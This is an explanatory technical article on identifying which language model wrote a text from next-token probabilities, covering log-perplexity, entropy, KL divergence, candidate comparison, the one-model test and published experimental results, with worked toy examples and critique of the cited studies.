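# Identifying which language model wrote a text from next-token probabilities

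## What next-token probabilities say about a text's source

Attributing a text to a language model means working out which model, if any, produced it. An investigator usually starts with the text and a few candidate models. A university may want to know whether a student used a particular banned model on an assignment. A company may want to know whether a report came from its approved in-house assistant or from an outside product. Sometimes the model's provider has kept a log of its outputs, or has hidden a statistical mark in them that it can later check for, which makes attribution easier. Often the investigator has neither and must work from the text alone.

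A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Different models compute different probabilities, so their word choices form different patterns over a long enough text. An investigator with access to a suspect model's probabilities can check how probable each word in the text was under that model and judge whether the model is a plausible source. This judgement is statistical, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* that tracing a text after the fact, with no mark to check, generally gives probabilistic conclusions rather than a cryptographic guarantee.

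### How a model draws its words

The unit is the token, a word or a fragment of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

This list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from it at random, adds the token to the text, and has the model compute a new distribution for the next position. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

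Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, illustrate this with a prompt that asks a model to complete a sentence beginning "The sun". The model gives "is" a probability of 0.40, "was" 0.25 and "also" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words. If it draws "also", the probability of "rises" as the next word is 0.88, because of Hemingway's novel. If it draws "is", the probability of "rises" is only 0.001, and "shining" is the most likely next word at 0.45. Because one draw can change the probabilities of all later tokens, any method that scores a text has to score each token given the tokens before it.

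Users can also change the distribution before a token is drawn. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, describes the two usual controls, temperature and top_p. A higher temperature makes the output more random. The top_p setting limits the draw to the most probable tokens that together make up a chosen share of the total probability. An investigator seldom knows which settings the writer used, so the probabilities they compute may differ somewhat from those used to generate the text.

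### Scoring a text

The generator is the language model, person or other process that produced the text. The evaluator is the language model whose next-token probabilities the investigator uses to score the text. The investigator wants to know whether the evaluator is also the generator.

Suppose the text has $N$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and let $p_n$ be the evaluator's next-token distribution at position $n$. Multiplying the probabilities $p_n(y_n)$ together gives the probability of the whole text, which is a vanishingly small number for anything longer than a sentence. It is easier to take logarithms and average. The result is the log-perplexity:

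$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_n(y_n)$$

Log-perplexity is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is lower when the evaluator assigns higher probabilities to the actual tokens. In the example above, the two tokens that turn "The sun" into "The sun also rises" had probabilities 0.20 and 0.88, which give a log-perplexity of 0.87 nats. Radvand and colleagues also consider "The sun dances quietly", for which the evaluator's probabilities are 0.005 and 0.007 and the log-perplexity is 5.13 nats.

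A low score alone is not enough to conclude that the evaluator wrote the text. "The sun is shining" scores 0.86, and any person or model might have written it. The investigator needs to compare the score with a benchmark, and the natural one is the average score of the evaluator's own text.

That benchmark is the entropy. For a single position with distribution $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

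Entropy is high where many continuations are plausible and low where one dominates. If the text came from a different generator, with distribution $q$, the expected score under the evaluator is the cross-entropy:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_y q(y)\ln p(y)$$

The tokens now turn up at the generator's rates, while the evaluator's probabilities still set the score for each one. Subtracting the generator's own entropy from the cross-entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

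$$D(q\,\|\,p) = H(q,p) - H(q) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

It measures how far the two distributions differ, in nats per token. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical.

For a real text, each of these quantities is an average over positions, where the distributions at each position are conditional on the tokens before it. The evaluator's entropy depends only on the evaluator's distributions, so an investigator who has those distributions can compute it for any text, whoever wrote it. Cross-entropy also depends on the generator's distributions, which the investigator does not have if the generator is unknown.

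### A three-token example

In a toy language with three tokens, a, b and c, the probability of each token doesn't depend on the tokens before it. The evaluator assigns the three tokens probabilities $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, and the generator assigns them $q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$.

| Token | Evaluator's probability $p$ | Generator's probability $q$ | Evaluator's score $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
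| b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.61 |

The evaluator's log-perplexity on its own text tends to the entropy of $p$, 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03 nats. On the other generator's text, the same scores are weighted by $q$ instead, so the log-perplexity tends to 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.5 × 1.61 = 1.30 nats. The gap of 0.27 nats equals the KL divergence because $q$ contains the same three probabilities as $p$ in a different order and therefore also has an entropy of 1.03 nats.

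This is only a tendency, and short texts can depart from it. In a text of ten tokens, five a's, three b's and two c's score 1.03, while two a's, three b's and five c's score 1.30. Only three draws have to differ to turn one text into the other, which happens often enough by chance. As the number of tokens $N$ grows, the random variation in the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, while the gap stays the same.

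The example is a favorable case because the two entropies match. If the generator instead never uses b, and picks a with probability 0.63 and c with probability 0.37, the evaluator's log-perplexity on that text also tends to 1.03, the same as on its own. Yet the KL divergence is about 0.37 nats, which is larger than before. The two sources are easier to tell apart in principle, since an evaluator that uses b with probability 0.3 would almost certainly use it in a long text, but the average score doesn't show the difference. Text from a generator that always picks a scores 0.69, well below what the evaluator's own text would get. A score far below the evaluator's entropy is therefore as unusual for its own text as one far above it.

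An investigator who also has the other model's probabilities can avoid this problem by scoring the text under both models. On text from $q$, the log-perplexity under $q$ tends to $H(q)$ and the log-perplexity under $p$ tends to $H(q,p)$. The second limit exceeds the first by the KL divergence, which is positive whenever the models differ. For the generator that never uses b, the scores under $q$ and $p$ are about 0.66 and 1.03 respectively.

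Real language models do not draw tokens independently, as "The sun also rises" shows, so the textbook results for independent draws do not apply to them. Radvand and colleagues prove that the log-perplexity of a long text is still likely to be close to the average cross-entropy, and that the probability of a deviation of a given size falls exponentially with the number of tokens. Their formal tests rely on this result.

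### Which question is the investigator asking?

If the investigator has a list of candidate models, the natural method is to compute the text's probability under each one and pick the model that gives the highest. This method, candidate comparison, always picks a model, even if none of the candidates wrote the text. The result is therefore informative if the investigator knows that the true generator is on the list (a closed set), but it may only be the least bad fit if the true generator could be missing (an open set).

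Radvand and colleagues also designed a test to decide whether a text came from a set of approved models or a set of prohibited ones, without having to identify the specific model. They had in mind institutions with their own systems, such as Purdue University's GenAI Studio or Goldman Sachs's GS AI Assistant, where a compliance officer may only need to know which set the text came from.

Other investigators suspect one model and have no list of alternatives. A one-model test decides whether that model or something else wrote the text, which makes the question open-set. The other source could be another model, a person or any other process. The investigator doesn't have to name an alternative beforehand, but the test can't work against every alternative. Radvand and colleagues have to assume that the unknown source differs from the suspected model by some minimum distance, because the test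 would attribute a near-copy's text to the suspected model.

A one-model test can be wrong in two ways. A false positive attributes a text to the suspected model when something else produced it, and a false negative fails to attribute a text that the model did produce. The false positive is the error that matters for a student facing a misconduct hearing, so Radvand and colleagues design their tests to keep the false positive rate below a level the user chooses.

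A coarser task is to identify the model family a text came from. A model family is a group of models from one developer or lineage that share architecture, data or weights. *Origin Tracing and Detecting of LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) scores its results by family, grouping GPT-J with GPT-Neo because EleutherAI released both. Knowing the family may be enough for someone enforcing a ban on one company's products. But a model that learns from another model's output can reasonably be assigned to two families. Li and colleagues trace Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, to both LLaMA and ChatGPT, which come from competing companies.

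### What the investigator can get from the model

All of these methods need the evaluator's next-token probabilities, but access to them varies. White-box access means being able to read the exact probabilities. Anyone with the necessary hardware has this access to models with downloadable weights, such as those in the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families.

Sampling access, which papers often call the black-box setting, means being able to draw outputs from the model without seeing its probabilities. The investigator can still estimate the distribution at a given position by feeding the model the text up to that point many times and counting how often each token comes next. If "also" follows "The sun" in 200 of 1,000 draws, its estimated probability is 0.20. The investigator must repeat this at every position in the text, which is laborious, and the estimates are poor for rare tokens.

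An investigator with no access to the suspected model has to score the text with a different model, called a surrogate evaluator, and hope that its probabilities are close enough to the suspected model's.

Commercial interfaces used to blur these levels, because several of them returned token probabilities for models whose weights were secret. In 2023 Li and colleagues could treat GPT-3 as a white-box model for this reason. That route has narrowed a lot:

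- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the request for them unless they switch the model's reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that option. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that these three can still return them.
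- **Google.** On the company's developer forum, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported that log-probabilities worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash and had stopped working on the newer models. The reply was that this is intended, and that the 3.X models no longer return them.
- **Anthropic.** Radvand and colleagues list the Claude interface among those that do not expose token probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which covers software written for OpenAI's interface, marks the request for them as "Ignored".
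- **Cohere.** Radvand and colleagues list its chat interface among those that do provide them.

A provider marked "yes" on this list may still not return the log-probabilities an investigator needs. OpenAI returns them only for tokens the model has just generated and at most 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position, so an investigator can't directly score a finished essay. The investigator could submit the essay a piece at a time, request one more token after each piece, and check whether the essay's actual next token is among the 20. If it isn't, the investigator learns only that its probability was low, and these low-probability tokens contribute most to the log-perplexity. For most leading commercial models, an investigator outside the company should therefore plan on using sampling access or a surrogate model.

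### What attribution is not

People often confuse attribution with human-versus-machine detection, which decides only whether a model wrote a text, not which one. The two tasks use many of the same statistics, but a score that distinguishes machine-written text from human writing doesn't necessarily show which model wrote it.

Watermarking changes how the model picks its tokens so that someone who knows the rule can detect the watermark later. One well-known scheme splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes the green ones slightly more likely. Watermarking needs the provider's cooperation and cannot identify text that the model generated without a watermark. Providers also have a reason not to use it. Radvand and colleagues cite an internal OpenAI survey in which about 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

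A model's owner can plant a fingerprint in its weights by training it to give a peculiar response to a secret trigger. The owner can later use the trigger to show that someone else's product is a copy. This requires querying the suspect model, so it can't identify which model wrote a given essay. Liu and colleagues note that some authors call these trigger schemes fingerprinting and others call them watermarking. They would reserve "fingerprint" for traits that a model has anyway and "watermark" for anything deliberately added. Under those definitions, the statistical traces in ordinary model output are fingerprints, while planted triggers are watermarks.

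### From GLTR to formal tests

The statistics in use today predate the question of which model wrote a text. *GLTR* (2019), by Gehrmann and colleagues, presented a tool to help people spot generated text by eye, using simple properties of a language model's predictions. The main ones were the average log-likelihood of the tokens (log-perplexity with the sign reversed), each token's rank among the model's predictions, and the model's entropy at each position. The tool was based on the assumption that text generators favour probable tokens more than people do. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written Chinese text, still describes all three statistics among its detectors. Like *GLTR*, it is meant for distinguishing human from machine text.

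In 2023, Li and colleagues found that scores used to tell machine text from human writing did not work for identifying which model wrote a text. With GPT-2 as the evaluator, a simple threshold on log-perplexity correctly identified 89.3% of GPT-2's texts when human writing was the only alternative. But when they plotted the scores of texts from several models, the scores overlapped too much to separate the sources. DetectGPT, a more elaborate detector that compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself, had the same problem.

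Li and colleagues built a tool named Sniffer, which scores each text under four open models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and LLaMA) and compares the scores. The four models divide text into tokens differently, so Sniffer first converts the token scores into word scores. For each of the six pairs of models, it then computes the share of words on which one model's score is lower than the other's, and two measures of the correlation between their word scores. With the four overall scores, that makes 22 numbers per text. A linear classifier learns from examples which combinations of these numbers go with which source. Li and colleagues hoped that the models' scores would be similar for human writing and differ more for generated text. The same 22 numbers could also help identify text from a model that was not among the four, which they tested with ChatGPT. They also reported that tracing gets harder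 as models get stronger, which suggests that it would be harder still with the models of 2026.

Sniffer needs labelled examples from each source and has no guaranteed limit on its error rate. In a 2025 paper, since revised and extended, Radvand and colleagues propose tests that need no training and work on a single text. They prove that the false positive and false negative rates both fall exponentially as the text gets longer, provided that the sources are distinguishable and the investigator can either read the evaluator's probabilities or draw enough samples to estimate them.

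## Testing a text against candidate models whose probabilities are available

An investigator with white-box access to the candidate models can score a finished text without generating any new text. In one pass per model, the software feeds in the prompt, if the investigator has it, followed by the text, and records the next-token distribution at every position. Radvand and colleagues base two tests on these distributions. One compares candidate models and uses only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the text. The other tests a single model and also uses the entropy at each position, so it needs the complete distributions.

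### Making the scores comparable

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it is a poor basis for comparing models that split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits an essay into 300 tokens and another's splits it into 250. If both models give the whole essay a probability of $e^{-600}$, neither is the more plausible source. But the first has a log-perplexity of 2.0 nats and the second 2.4, so log-perplexity would favor the first only because its tokens are shorter.

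Radvand and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the models share a vocabulary, or that re-tokenizing the text can map one vocabulary onto another. A simpler remedy is to add up each model's token scores and compare the totals without dividing by $N$. This works because every model gives the essay a probability as a string of characters, however it splits the essay into tokens. Dividing every total by the same number of words or characters also works. The investigator also has to score the end-of-text token for every candidate or for none.

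A model can produce the same string through different tokenizations. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) gives the example of the code fragment "a!=b", which GPT-2 can produce as three tokens, with "!=" as a single token, or as four, with "!" and "=" separate. The finished text doesn't show which tokenization the model used, so the string's probability is the sum over both. If the three-token version had a probability of 0.020 and the four-token version 0.001, the string's probability would be 0.021. A tokenizer returns only one standard tokenization, so a score based on that alone would be 3.91 nats instead of 3.86.

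An essay has too many possible tokenizations to list, because their number grows rapidly with length. Canonne and colleagues therefore estimate their total probability with an algorithm called EVAL+, which looks for alternatives only within short blocks of tokens. The user chooses the maximum block length, called the depth $d$. For a sequence of up to $d$ tokens, EVAL+ lists the sequences of length $d$ that spell the same string and adds up their probabilities. For a longer sequence, it splits off an opening block of one token, then of two, and so on up to $d$. For each split, it multiplies the block's estimated probability by an estimate for the rest of the text, which it gets by applying the same procedure again. It then adds up the products.

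Canonne and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound, because EVAL+ misses any alternative tokenization that doesn't fit within the blocks. They set $d$ to 2 in their experiments to keep the computation manageable. However, the published pseudocode can count the same tokenization more than once. With a depth of 2, for example, it counts the standard tokenization of a four-token text twice, once by splitting off one token at a time and once by splitting off a pair. An implementation must remove these duplicates for its total to be a true lower bound.

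EVAL+ was developed to attribute large sets of code samples. For a single prose essay, the correction matters only if it differs between two candidates by about as much as their totals do. It could reverse a lead of 1 nat but is unlikely to reverse one of 100 nats.

### The candidate comparison

Once the scores are in a common unit, the comparison is simple:

1. Choose the candidates and obtain white-box access to each one.
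2. Tokenize the text with each candidate's own tokenizer and run the candidate over it.
3. Take minus the logarithm of the probability that the candidate gave to each actual token, and add these up.
4. Attribute the text to the candidate with the lowest total.

Radvand and colleagues state the test for two sets of models, one prohibited and one approved. The default assumption is that an approved model wrote the text. The test rejects this if some prohibited model gives the text a lower score than every approved model does. Confusing one approved model with another therefore doesn't affect the result. But each model the investigator adds to the prohibited set could by chance give the text a lower score than all the approved ones, which raises the risk of a false positive. Adding approved models raises the risk of a false negative in the same way.

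The true generator gets the lowest score on average because every other candidate's expected score is higher by the KL divergence, which is never negative. To see why, write $q$ for the generator's distribution at some position and $p$ for another candidate's. Since $\ln x$ is never greater than $x - 1$,

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = -\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \;\ge\; -\sum_y q(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} - 1\right) = 1 - \sum_y p(y) \;\ge\; 0$$

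where the sums run over the tokens that the generator can produce. The candidate's probabilities for those tokens add up to at most one, which gives the last step.

This advantage accumulates over the text. If the divergence averages 0.1 nats per token, the true generator's expected lead is 30 nats after 300 tokens. The actual lead will differ because the generator sometimes draws tokens that another model favors. Radvand and colleagues allow for this by giving each model's score a margin of half the expected gap. The generator still has the lower score if its score is less than half the gap above its expected value and the other model's score is less than half the gap below its own.

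For their guarantee, Radvand and colleagues assume that the KL divergence between any prohibited and any approved model, averaged over the text, is at least some minimum $\epsilon_1$ in both directions. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because no test can separate two models that give identical distributions.

A candidate that gives any token in the text a probability of exactly zero cannot have written the text, and its score is infinite. This conclusion depends on how well the investigator knows how the candidate would have been run, because a top_p limit can turn a small probability into zero.

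### When the true generator is missing

If the real source has distribution $r$ and is not on the list, the comparison still picks a candidate. The expected score under candidate $i$ is

$$H(r, p_i) = H(r) + D(r\,\|\,p_i)$$

The first term is the same for all candidates, so the candidate with the smallest divergence from the real source tends to get the lowest score. That candidate might be a close relative of the missing model, which would make the result at least a clue to the source. But it might also be the strongest model on the list. Developers train language models by lowering their log-perplexity on very large collections of text, so a stronger model usually gives lower scores to almost any text, including human-written text.

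A large difference in probability between two candidate models does not show whether either of them wrote the text. Suppose a student writes a 300-token essay unaided, and a strong model scores it at 2.6 nats per token and a weak one at 3.0. The difference over the whole essay is 120 nats, so the essay is about $10^{52}$ times as probable under the strong model. This is overwhelming evidence that the strong model fits the essay better than the weak one, even though neither model wrote it.

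Memorized text is an extreme case. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*. The model's average entropy was only 0.11 bits per token, or about 0.08 nats, and its log-perplexity was lower still. In effect, the model gave each next token a probability of about 99%. A comparison that included Llama 3.1 8B as a candidate would attribute Lewis Carroll's words to it, unless another candidate had memorized them better.

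One way to check the best-fitting model is to see whether its score is normal for text it wrote itself. The strong model in the student's case scored 2.6 nats on the essay, but its average entropy there might be only 2.2. It fits the essay better than its rival does, but over 300 tokens its own text would be unlikely to score that far above its average entropy.

### The one-model test

The one-model test applies this check to a single suspect and needs no rival. The investigator runs the suspected model over the text and computes the log-perplexity $\ell$ and the model's entropy $h$, averaged over the same positions. The test attributes the text to the model if

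$$|\ell - h| \le t$$

for a tolerance $t$ that the investigator sets in advance.

The default assumption is that the suspected model did not write the text, which Radvand and colleagues compare to the presumption of innocence. A smaller tolerance $t$ makes the text harder to attribute to the model, which lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. They suggest a small tolerance when an attribution can lead to punishment, and a larger one when the test only selects texts for a person to review.

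Computing the entropy on the text under test matters because some texts are more predictable than others, whoever writes them. Radvand and colleagues give a small example with two continuations of "The sun". "The sun also rises" and "The sun is shining" have almost the same log-perplexity, 0.87 and 0.86 nats, but their benchmarks differ because the model has many plausible continuations after "is" and very few after "also". If the remaining words at each position are treated as a single token, the benchmark, which is the average entropy, is 0.99 nats for the first and 1.34 for the second. The first scores 0.12 below its benchmark and the second 0.49 below. Two tokens are far too few for a verdict, but over a whole essay the same correction prevents a predictable subject from counting as evidence of machine authorship.

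Radvand and colleagues also offer a one-sided version, which attributes the text to the model whenever $\ell - h \le t$, however far the score is below the benchmark. It suits texts that open with a human-written passage, which raises the average. However, it also attributes to the model any text that is more predictable than the model's own writing should be.

*Alice in Wonderland* is such a text, and even the two-sided version would probably misattribute it. The entropy on the excerpt is about 0.08 nats and log-perplexity cannot be negative, so the gap between them is at most 0.08. With any larger tolerance, the test would attribute the book to Llama 3.1 8B.

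Mudireddy and colleagues measure the gap in a way that does expose the problem. They compare it with the amount by which the score should vary by chance, which they call the log-deviation:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{Var}_{p_n}\!\left(-\ln p_n(y)\right)}$$

Each variance measures how much the score at one position would vary if the model drew the token itself. When the model is nearly certain of every token, $\lambda$ is tiny, and the *Alice* excerpt lies several log-deviations below its benchmark. A two-sided rule based on $\lambda$ would therefore reject it. Mudireddy and colleagues suggest only an upper threshold, three log-deviations above the entropy, which would still attribute the excerpt to the model. They regard unusually low scores as a sign that a text was in the model's training data.

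### Why dependence between tokens does not spoil the test

Both tests rely on a long text's log-perplexity being close to its expected value. The ordinary law of large numbers guarantees this only for independent tokens, so Radvand and colleagues need a different argument.

For each token, the method takes the evaluator's score and subtracts the score expected at that position given the earlier tokens. The difference is positive if the token was more surprising than expected and negative if it was less. The expected value of the next difference is always zero, whatever the earlier tokens were, because the expected score already takes them into account. A running total of such differences is called a martingale.

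The usual illustration is a gambler who plays only fair games. The rounds are not independent, because the gambler can use earlier results to choose the next game and stake. But no choice makes the next round favorable, so the average gain per round stays close to zero over many rounds if no single stake is too large. Similarly, one unusual word can send a text in a new direction, but it does not make later words more surprising than the evaluator's updated distributions imply. The benchmark changes with the text, and the log-perplexity stays close to it.

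The condition on the stakes is hard to prove because a single token's score has no upper limit. If the evaluator wrote the text, however, very high scores are rare. A token with a probability of one in a million scores 13.8 nats, but the evaluator samples it only about once in a million draws. Radvand and colleagues show that this rarity bounds the variation for any set of distributions, and that the bound grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

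A different generator might often choose tokens to which the evaluator assigns almost zero probability. To handle this case, the analysis assumes that every probability the evaluator assigns is either zero or at least some small number $\epsilon$. Such a minimum always exists because computers store numbers with limited precision, and the result depends on $\epsilon$ only through its logarithm.

By the theorem, the log-perplexity is close to the average entropy if the evaluator wrote the text, and to the average cross-entropy if another generator did. Either way, large deviations become exponentially rarer as the text gets longer.

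Mudireddy and colleagues had already proved a version of the first part. They extended the asymptotic equipartition property, a result in information theory for simpler sources, to language models. Under this property, almost every long sequence from a source has a log-perplexity close to the source's entropy. Their proof doesn't assume that tokens are independent or that token statistics stay the same throughout a text.

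Their main result covers the limit as text length goes to infinity. For a text of fixed length, they argue informally for a much weaker bound, in which the probability of a deviation greater than $\alpha$ log-deviations is at most $1/\alpha^2$. At three log-deviations, this allows a false negative rate of up to 11%. Radvand and colleagues add the exponential rate. They also cover text from a different generator, which is needed to bound the false positive rate.

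Mudireddy and colleagues also tested the idea on texts they generated with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the log-perplexity stayed within two log-deviations of the entropy. When they used Llama 3.1 8B to score an article from *Harper's* magazine and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro, both had a log-perplexity several log-deviations above the entropy. This is encouraging, but they tested only one text by a person and one by another model.

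### A generator the one-model test cannot detect

The theorem establishes that a model's own text lands near that model's entropy. The one-model test relies on the converse, that text landing near the model's entropy came from the model. Mudireddy and colleagues did not prove the converse, and the generator that never uses b in the earlier toy language is a counterexample. A second counterexample shows that adjusting the tolerance cannot always fix the test.

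In the same language, let the evaluator's probabilities for a, b and c be $p = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$ and the generator's $q = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$. The evaluator's entropy is

$$H(p) = 0.5 \times 0.69 + 0.25 \times 1.39 + 0.25 \times 1.39 = 1.04$$

and the cross-entropy on the generator's text is

$$H(q,p) = 0.5 \times 0.69 + 0.5 \times 1.39 = 1.04$$

The two are equal, so the generator's text gets the same average score as the evaluator's own text. The sources still differ considerably, with a KL divergence of 0.35 nats. The generator never uses c, which the evaluator uses a quarter of the time.

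The evaluator gives b and c the same score, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the log-perplexity, which therefore has the same distribution whichever source wrote the text. For any $t$, the test attributes the generator's texts to the evaluator exactly as often as it does the evaluator's own. The problem gets worse as the text gets longer, because both rates approach 100% for any positive tolerance.

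As before, scoring the text under both models settles the question:

| Source of the text | Expected score under the evaluator | Expected score under the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 1.04 | Infinite, because c has probability 0 |
| Generator | 1.04 | 0.69 |

The generator has the lower score on its own text, and the first c in a text by the evaluator rules the generator out. The comparison picks the wrong model only if the evaluator writes a text without any c, which has a probability of $0.75^N$ for N tokens, or about 0.3% for 20 tokens.

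The example works because two differences cancel. In general, the distance between the score of another generator's text and the evaluator's benchmark is

$$H(q,p) - H(p) = D(q\,\|\,p) - \big(H(p) - H(q)\big)$$

Differences between the generator's and evaluator's probabilities raise the score by the KL divergence. If the generator is less random than the evaluator, the score also falls by the difference between their entropies. Here both effects are 0.35 nats, so they cancel. With real models, the test fails even without exact cancellation whenever the difference between the two effects is smaller than the tolerance. A low temperature makes a generator less random and could bring the two effects closer together.

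Radvand and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. Their bound on false positives applies only if the average cross-entropy differs from the evaluator's average entropy by more than some positive $\epsilon_2$ and the tolerance is less than $\epsilon_2/2$. The bound on false negatives doesn't need this assumption, because it concerns only the suspected model's own text.

They also give a sufficient condition for the separation, which is that the KL divergence exceeds the evaluator's entropy. This is a strong requirement for two language models. The pair in the earlier three-token example doesn't meet it, with a KL divergence of 0.27 nats and an evaluator entropy of 1.03 nats, but the one-model test could still distinguish the two sources given enough text.

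In a real case, the investigator cannot check the separation assumption, because that would require the distributions of an unknown source. The candidate comparison also rests on an assumption, but there the investigator has both models and can measure how far apart they are. If the probabilities of a plausible alternative source are available, scoring the text under that model too is therefore safer than relying on the one-model test alone.

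### How well the candidate comparison worked on four models

Radvand and colleagues tested the comparison with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and Qwen 32B (7B means 7 billion parameters). They sampled 500 passages each from XSum, a collection of BBC news articles, and SQuAD, which contains paragraphs from Wikipedia. They gave each model the first 30 tokens of a passage and had it generate a 300-token version. They then treated each model in turn as the only prohibited model, with the other three as the approved set.

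| Prohibited model | False positives, XSum | False positives, SQuAD | False negatives, XSum | False negatives, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 14% | 10% |
| Falcon 7B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Qwen 32B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The false positive rate never exceeded 2%. The false negative rate was at most 4%, except for Llama 3, where it was 14% on news and 10% on Wikipedia material.

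These rates may be based on fewer texts than the 500 passages suggest. All sixteen are multiples of 2%, which is what 50 texts per rate would produce. With 500 texts, rates such as 0.6% or 3.4% would be possible, and some would probably round to odd percentages. Radvand and colleagues do not give the number of texts behind each rate, so 50 is an inference. If 50 is right, a false positive rate of 2% is one text, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 11%. Even a rate of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. Llama 3's 14% would be seven texts, with an interval from about 6% to 27%. The results would still show that the comparison works well, but they could not establish a false positive rate low enough for a disciplinary case.

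Radvand and colleagues attribute Llama 3's missed texts to its similarity to Llama 2. The table only partly supports this. In a candidate comparison, every text wrongly attributed to one model is also a missed text for the model that wrote it. On XSum, Llama 3 was the only model with any missed texts. If both kinds of error rate come from the same set of texts, then Llama 3 wrote all the texts wrongly attributed to Llama 2 and to Falcon, and Falcon is not related to Llama 3. On SQuAD, the texts wrongly attributed to Qwen must have come from Llama 3 or Falcon, neither of which belongs to Qwen's family. A count of how many of each model's texts were attributed to each candidate would show how much of the error is due to similarity within model families.

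Tokenization might also have contributed. Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times as large as Llama 2's, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, less probable tokens. Radvand and colleagues' decision rule, as written, compares averages per token, which would put Llama 3 at a disadvantage unless the scores are first converted to a common unit. However, Qwen also has a very large vocabulary, and the test missed none of its texts.

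Every text in this experiment came from one of the four candidates, so the error rates don't measure what happens when the real generator is not a candidate.

### How well the one-model test worked against human writing

Radvand and colleagues tested the one-model rule on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 32B and GPT-NeoX Erebus, a 20-billion-parameter model trained on stories and novels. The alternative was always human text. They took 500 human-written passages each from XSum, SQuAD and stories on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, and had the models continue the first 30 tokens of each passage as before. They used the one-sided test because both versions of a passage begin with the same 30 human-written tokens.

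The table shows the share of each model's texts that the test correctly attributed when it wrongly attributed at most 1% of human texts. The table also includes results from a threshold on log-perplexity alone for comparison.

| Collection | Score | Llama 3 8B | Erebus 20B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news) | Log-perplexity alone | 89% | 2% | 99% |
| XSum (news) | Log-perplexity minus entropy | 97% | 100% | 100% |
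| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | Log-perplexity alone | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | Log-perplexity minus entropy | 96% | 92% | 72% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | Log-perplexity alone | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | Log-perplexity minus entropy | 90% | 99% | 100% |

Subtracting the entropy makes the most difference on SQuAD. Factual writing allows little choice of words, so people and models write similar sentences and both get low scores. At this false positive rate, log-perplexity alone detects almost none of the models' texts, while the corrected score detects most of them. On the Reddit stories the correction does not always help, and for Llama 3 it lowers the share detected from 100% to 90%.

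The test also did as well as or better than Binoculars in seven of the nine combinations. Binoculars is a detector that divides a text's log-perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under another. The largest difference was for Qwen on SQuAD, where the test caught 72% of the texts and Binoculars caught 26%.

These results do not directly test the theorem's guarantee, because Radvand and colleagues set the threshold from the scores of the human texts, so that at most 1% of them would fall below it. To get the same false positive rate elsewhere, an investigator needs a similar collection of human writing to set the threshold, and the rate may not hold if the disputed text differs from that writing. With 500 human passages, 1% is five passages, so a few unusual ones can shift the threshold noticeably.

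Detection rates also depend on the experimental set-up. In another experiment, Radvand and colleagues capped the generated texts at 200 tokens and trimmed each pair of human and machine texts to the same number of words. With exact probabilities, the test detected 87% of Llama 3's SQuAD texts, 48% of Erebus's and 52% of Qwen's. It detected all of the stories from all three models, up from 90% for Llama 3 and 99% for Erebus in the main experiment.

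The experiment's main limitation for attribution is that it compares the candidate model with human writers rather than with other models. A student accused of using Llama 3 might have used Qwen instead, and the experiment doesn't measure how often the test would attribute Qwen's text to Llama 3. The two-text comparison by Mudireddy and colleagues included only one text by another model, which is too few to estimate an error rate. Radvand and colleagues assume, as a working hypothesis, that language models resemble one another more than they resemble people. If that is right, a threshold that wrongly attributes 1% of human texts to a model will probably wrongly attribute a larger share of other models' texts to it.

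## How much text a reliable attribution needs

Radvand and colleagues prove bounds on the error rates of both tests, from which an investigator can calculate how many tokens are needed for a given error rate. The simplest bound requires a text as long as a novel, although the tests appear to work on a few paragraphs. The difference arises mostly because the proofs are conservative, but also because the experiments were easy.

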